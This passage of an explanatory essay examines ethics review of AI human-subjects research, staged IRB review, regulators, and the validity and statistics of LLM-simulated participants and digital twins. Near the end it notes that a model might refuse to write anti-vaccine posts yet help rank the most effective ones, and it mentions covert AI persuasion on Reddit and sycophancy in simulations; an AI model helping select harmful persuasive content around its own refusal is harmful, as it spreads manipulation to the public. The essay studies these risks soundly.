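SACHRP conceded part of this, writing that many foreseeable harms extend beyond any one institution and "would be better addressed at a federal level." It warned that leaving them to individual institutions would create a patchwork of protections. It recommended that HHS consult the groups that AI research is likely to affect and consider harms to them when deciding which projects to fund. Native American tribes already have some protection of this kind because they are sovereign and can adapt the Common Rule to their own communities, but most other groups, including the members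 of an online forum, cannot do this.

A university can also give the task to a separate body. Stanford has an Ethics and Society Review, in which researchers consider their project's risks to society before they receive funding. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) call this a valuable step but worry that its repeated rounds of review would cause delays at universities with fewer resources.

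Distant political effects seem better suited to a separate review. Leaving harm to outsiders out of the board's assessment is harder to justify when the study itself reaches them. If a bot posts in a forum, people may read its comments without ever replying, and the researchers may collect no information about them. These readers would not be human subjects, even if a comment upset them badly. A board could consider this kind of harm without predicting public policy, but it would need clearer authority to do so.

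### Review by stage of development

Tamiko Eto, a specialist in research compliance, and two colleagues proposed a different change, which is to match the review to how far the AI system has developed. They began with medical research in *A Novel, Streamlined Approach to the IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence Human* (Eto, Lifson and Vidal, 2025). The 2026 paper extends the idea to social, behavioral and educational research. It describes three stages:

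1. **Discovery.** Researchers train the system, usually on existing data. Nobody uses its outputs to make decisions, and the board concentrates on where the data came from, whether they are suitable and how the researchers protect them.
2. **Validation.** People may see and rate the outputs, but no real decision depends on them. The board looks at accuracy, bias and safety testing.
3. **Deployment in research.** The outputs influence real decisions or outcomes, and the board applies its closest scrutiny.

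In the third stage, Eto and colleagues want people to be able to override the AI without penalty. Researchers need a plan for shutting the system down and a monitoring plan that sets out who will check what, how often, and which results would stop the study. They may hide the AI for a good scientific reason, but they must then debrief participants. This is stricter than the Common Rule, which requires debriefing after a waiver only "whenever appropriate."

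Therabot fits this scheme well. Its developers tested its responses before relying on it to help patients, and the trial was the third stage. The shutdown plan would also have drawn attention to participants' disappointment at the end.

The bus fare study does not fit these stages well. The researchers are using a finished commercial model to learn about people, not developing a system. For social research, Eto and colleagues ask whether the AI meaningfully influences decisions about someone's rights, opportunities, treatment, evaluation or access to services. A chat about bus fares does not, which suggests the study belongs in the second stage. But they also describe the third stage as the one where AI influences behavior, and the experiment is meant to influence people.

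A companion chatbot that talks to lonely students every night for a month is much riskier than a chat about bus fares. But a test based on the stage of development could put both in the second stage, because the companion chatbot makes no decisions about the students' grades or services. For studies like these, a board would learn more about the risk from the length and topic of the conversations and the participants' vulnerability than from the stage of development.

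There is also little evidence that staged review works. Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls it "an emerging gold standard." But Eto and colleagues developed it by presenting fictional cases to review professionals and collecting feedback, much of it grateful. They criticize an earlier pilot at the Department of Veterans Affairs for measuring reviewers' attitudes without showing that participants were any safer, a criticism that also applies to their own framework.

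The University of Washington has used a version of it since August 2025. Its board reviews one stage at a time and generally consults AI experts on the second and third. Studies in the first two stages usually don't need a full board meeting. The policy covers only research that the medical school leads and that recruits the university's patients or uses its medical system's data, so a political scientist's persuasion experiment at the same university would go through ordinary review.

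### Who can issue guidance now

HHS closed SACHRP in 2025, so it is considering changes to the Common Rule, including wider exemptions, without the committee that had warned it about the existing exemptions. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees compliance with the rule, can still publish guidance. It held a workshop with a session on the difficulties of applying the rule to AI research (OHRP, 2024), but the workshop did not create requirements that review boards could enforce.

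The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority over chatbots that count as medical devices. UMass Lowell warns researchers that a product called a "wellness" app may still count as one if the study tests whether it treats a disease. Heinz told Valley News that he doubts Therabot will ever win FDA approval, because the agency is used to products that stay the same. States are also making rules. Valley News reported that a Vermont law signed in June 2026 allows patients to receive mental health advice written by AI only after a licensed professional has checked it. If the law applies to research, it would be hard to run a trial in Vermont in which a chatbot replies immediately.

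Private groups have filled some of the gap. The MRCT Center and the review company WCG wrote the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which gives boards a decision tree and advice for each stage of development. But it is meant for clinical research, and boards don't have to follow it.

*Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards*, a newsletter from Eto's organization, techinhsr, describes two broader European texts from spring 2026. In April the European Data Protection Board opened a consultation on how EU data protection law applies to scientific research. Its draft treats adherence to ethical standards, including review by an ethics committee, as one sign that a project is genuine research. In May the European Research Area Forum released the third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research. The guidelines are not binding and address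 researchers, research organizations and funders, but not ethics committees.

According to the newsletter, neither text explains how a committee should evaluate an AI study, and many reviewers do not know enough about AI to work it out themselves. Eto's organization promotes the staged framework as the remedy, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But the University of Washington evidently sees a shortage of expertise too, since it brings in AI specialists for the later stages.

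## Do simulated participants need ethics review, and can they spare real ones?

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by having a language model answer the questions instead of people, because then they have nobody to upset or deceive. A board may still need to review the study, depending on where the material in the prompts comes from. The study's value depends on how closely the model's answers match people's.

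### How researchers simulate a participant

The bus fare researchers could replace their 500 adults with 500 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people, such as a retired teacher in Ohio who votes Republican and rarely takes the bus. They would match the personas to the adult population in age, income and politics. Each prompt would give the model one persona and tell it to answer as that person would. Half of the prompts would also include an argument for the fare rise, and the other half a neutral text. The model would rate the fare rise from 0 to 100. Its answers vary from run to run, so the researchers might collect several for each persona. Their estimate of how much the argument persuades people is the difference between the average ratings in the two halves.

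A digital twin works the same way, except that its prompt contains information about one real person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They put each person's transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt, then compared the twin's answers to other questions with the person's own. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 survey questions.

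### Is there anyone to protect?

If the personas are invented, the simplest position is that a board has nothing to review, because the people they describe don't exist. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) accordingly reports no research with human subjects "besides usage of already available data." This is a sensible reading of the rule, since a board would have no consent form to read and no participant whose risks it could reduce.

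Some medical centers apply similar reasoning to synthetic patient data, artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns in real ones. According to Nature's *Synthetic data can benefit medical research* (2025), some universities and research institutions waive ethics review for studies that use such data instead of human data. WashU Medicine, in St. Louis, announced in 2021 that its researchers could use synthetic records. *Cedars-Sinai embraces synthetic data for faster research*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the Los Angeles hospital offers synthetic records without "lengthy approval processes."

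The reasoning is weaker for synthetic patient records because someone has to process real patients' records to make them. If the software copies an unusual case too closely, the synthetic record describes a real patient. PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* notes that developers and regulators have questioned how far such records remain personal data. A waiver is easy to defend for a researcher who receives a finished file already checked for near-copies, but the people who make the file still need oversight.

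Digital twins are harder to exempt from review because each is built to resemble a particular person. If the researchers know who that person is, each new answer from the twin may add to the private information they hold about that person. Under this second position, a study needs review whenever its simulation draws on identifiable people. Stanford's board approved the interview study, and Columbia's approved the creation of its twins.

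Park and colleagues worked with the Stanford board for more than six months, mostly because a life story is difficult to anonymize. They told participants that the models would "simulate how [they] might behave in specific situations" and that other researchers might get access for academic purposes only. They also warned that the models could become more powerful and infer more than was possible at the time. Participants can withdraw even after finishing, and the team will honor requests for 25 years to remove data.

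That is unusually thorough, but a twin still raises a problem that an ordinary survey does not. A person can skip a question about drug use, but their twin will usually answer it. The participants agreed to simulation in general without knowing which questions researchers would ask, and the right to withdraw helps only if they find out about a use they dislike.

The Stanford team has not released the interviews or the twins built from them, and it says that nobody will use them commercially. This limit matters because three of the researchers have since cofounded Simile, a company that simulates human behavior.

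Columbia's data are much easier to get. The original dataset, with answers from more than 2,000 people, is public and has been downloaded about 15,000 times. It leaves out the identifiers that would let outsiders contact participants. Anyone who downloads it can build the same twins. They probably don't need ethics review if they can't readily identify the participants.

This is close to what SACHRP meant when it asked about "virtual subjects." The committee also asked whether people would feel that researchers had violated their privacy by recreating sensitive information about them, even without their names. Many probably would if the information came from a two-hour life story. I expect fewer would mind if it came from a personality questionnaire, but a board could ask participants about this kind of reuse before the data become public.

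### Harm to people nobody asked

A third position is that the main wrong lies outside an ethics board's responsibilities. William Agnew, Kevin McKee and colleagues argued in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) that replacing participants with models conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding that justify involving people. If the bus fare researchers simulate recent immigrants, they can publish claims about what immigrants think without asking any immigrants.

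There is evidence that models misrepresent groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered questions about what it is like to have a certain identity. Its answers tended to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what members say about themselves. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins of people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics were more accurate.

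Better data and newer models can reduce some of this. In a November 2026 revision that uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points for twins based on demographics alone, but 2.7 for twins based on both interviews and surveys. The gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. Neither reduced gap was larger than the gap in how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. But the gap by religious attendance grew.

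Greater accuracy only partly answers the objection, because even a perfect twin can't complain that a question is insulting or raise a problem the researchers hadn't thought of. This matters most when somebody will act on the results. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) gives the examples of an employer that simulates burnout among its staff and a policymaker who simulates public opposition. Such uses may not count as research, so a review board might never hear of them. The paper recommends that review be proportionate to risk and that simulation supplement participation.

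*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends that institutions check whether simulation suits the population being studied, what validation with people it needs, how researchers will report it, and whether it could harm that population. These are good questions, but the Common Rule gives a review board little authority to ask them when a study has no human subjects. Journals and funders could ask them now and are better placed to judge whether a simulation is valid.

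### Predicting experiments is easier than predicting people

The best-known evidence for simulation comes from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants and found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and 476 measured treatment effects. The published version, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and correlations stayed high for studies unpublished at the model's training cutoff. Correlations were lower for a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large studies.

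Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that the model also estimated effects at about twice their real size. A correlation can't reveal this. If three arguments for the fare rise move real people by 1, 3 and 5 points, and the simulation predicts 2, 6 and 10, the correlation across arguments is a perfect 1, although every prediction is double the true effect.

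A correlation of 0.85 across treatments also does not imply a correlation of 0.85 across people. Each treatment effect is a difference between averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. If every simulated person who read the same argument gave the same rating, the averages could still be exactly right. The simulation would then rank the arguments correctly but could not show which people support the fare rise.

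At Columbia, Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the people their twins were based on. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. It averaged 0.15 for twins based only on demographics, so adding hundreds of answers per person helped somewhat. But the extra answers made no significant difference to the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's.

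The twins' answers also varied less than people's, reflected demographic stereotypes, and were too rational and well informed. Their average answer to a question was typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers calculate is roughly as imprecise as asking ten real people.

The newer Stanford results are better. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Park and colleagues' best prompted twins matched the person's answer 72.8% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The twins therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between those two scores. In economic games played for real money, however, they predicted individual choices no more closely than the sample average did.

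The two projects used different questions and models, so their results aren't directly comparable. Columbia mainly used GPT-4.1, though switching to several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much. Stanford mostly asked about established social and political attitudes, which a two-hour interview about someone's life may reveal quite well, while Columbia's questions ranged from luxury shopping to algorithmic hiring.

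Jacy Anthis and colleagues, who think simulation is promising, listed five challenges in 2025: too little diversity in the answers, bias against particular groups, sycophancy, "alienness" (human-looking answers produced in ways unlike human thinking) and poor generalization to new situations. Poor generalization is a particular problem because researchers have most to gain from simulation where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues report that only one of the 53 studies Anthis and colleagues reviewed compared a model's predictions with people's on new scenarios.

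Repeating a simulation doesn't solve this either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study that repeated a survey about plant-based meat over three weeks with both people and models. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human results.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for simply substituting a model for people. The study materials must not appear in the model's training data, and the model's errors must not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate. If a model overstates rich people's support for the fare rise and understates poor people's by the same amount, it can get the overall average right but the gap between rich and poor wrong. Researchers can rarely confirm the second condition without collecting the human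 answers they hoped to avoid.

They can instead collect some human answers and use them to correct the rest. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average like this:

**corrected average = human average − λ × (model average for the same people − model average for a large simulated sample)**

The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the model's answers affect the corrected average. Suppose 870 adults rate the fare rise at 52 on average. The model's ratings average 60 when it answers as each of those adults, and 61 when it answers as a very large simulated sample from the same population. With λ at 0.6, the corrected average is 52 − 0.6 × (60 − 61), or 52.6.

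The model overstates support by eight points in both of its averages, so the error cancels out. The remaining one-point difference suggests that the 870 adults are slightly less favorable than the population, so the formula raises the human average a little. This works only if the real and simulated people come from the same population and the researchers have not trained the model on the real people's answers.

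With unlimited simulated answers, the best λ is the person-level correlation, *r*, times the standard deviation of the human answers divided by that of the model's. If *r* is 0.36 and the standard deviations are 25 and 15, λ is 0.6. The number of people needed then falls by a fraction equal to *r* squared:

**people needed = people needed without the model × (1 − *r*²)**

Since 0.36 squared is about 0.13, 870 people plus the model's answers give the same standard error as 1,000 people alone, about 0.79 points. If the model's answers were uncorrelated with people's, λ would be zero and the researchers would need all 1,000.

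The savings in real applications have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined estimate was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another application that used two large social surveys, the gain reached 14%.

At Columbia's average correlation of 0.20, a study that would otherwise need 1,000 people would still need 960. Stanford's best prompted twins reached 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, which would reduce that to about 590. But the formula requires the correlation between recorded answers, and 0.64 is an estimate of the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher. The formula also assumes a nearly unlimited supply of people with equally detailed profiles, and Stanford had 1,052. Using the 0.85 from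 the treatment effects would give 278 people, but that is the wrong correlation for this formula.

More accurate models should let studies use fewer human participants, although the inconsistency of people's answers limits the reduction. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and model predictions.

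### Does simulation spare people from risky studies?

The ethical case for simulation is strongest for studies that would frighten, humiliate or deceive people. Some researchers have suggested using models to explore more dangerous versions of studies like the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Nobody would suffer in the simulation, so a review board would have good reason to prefer it if its results were accurate.

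But the correction formula needs real participants in the same study, and an experiment that is too dangerous for 1,000 people is also too dangerous for 870. Without real participants, researchers have to trust that a model which matched people in safer studies will match them in this one. Reproducing a famous experiment is poor evidence that it will, because the model may have read about the result. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic test but failed to reproduce the effect in a newly designed one. The twins also did worse on political topics and where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer, both of which are common in studies that use deception.

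Simulation could not have replaced the Zurich experiment on Reddit, because the researchers would have had no human data to check the simulated users against. But it might have helped them choose which arguments to try on volunteers.

Simulation can already spare people from some testing when researchers use it to pilot a study. A team with 20 draft messages can simulate responses to all of them and test only the most promising few on participants. The team can also use simulation to find confusing questions before anyone answers them. Bickley considers pilot testing a valuable use, and reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

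The same ranking ability creates a risk to people other than the participants. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone pick the most effective ones from a list. The Common Rule would not require a board to review a study that did this using only invented personas.

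Simulated pilots can also mislead researchers about how many people to recruit. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, even the twins built from both interviews and surveys overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a team that used such an estimate without correcting it would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people it needed. Those people would face the study's risks even though it would probably be too small to detect the effect. When a sample size is based on simulated effects, the board should ask whether the researchers have corrected for this overstatement.
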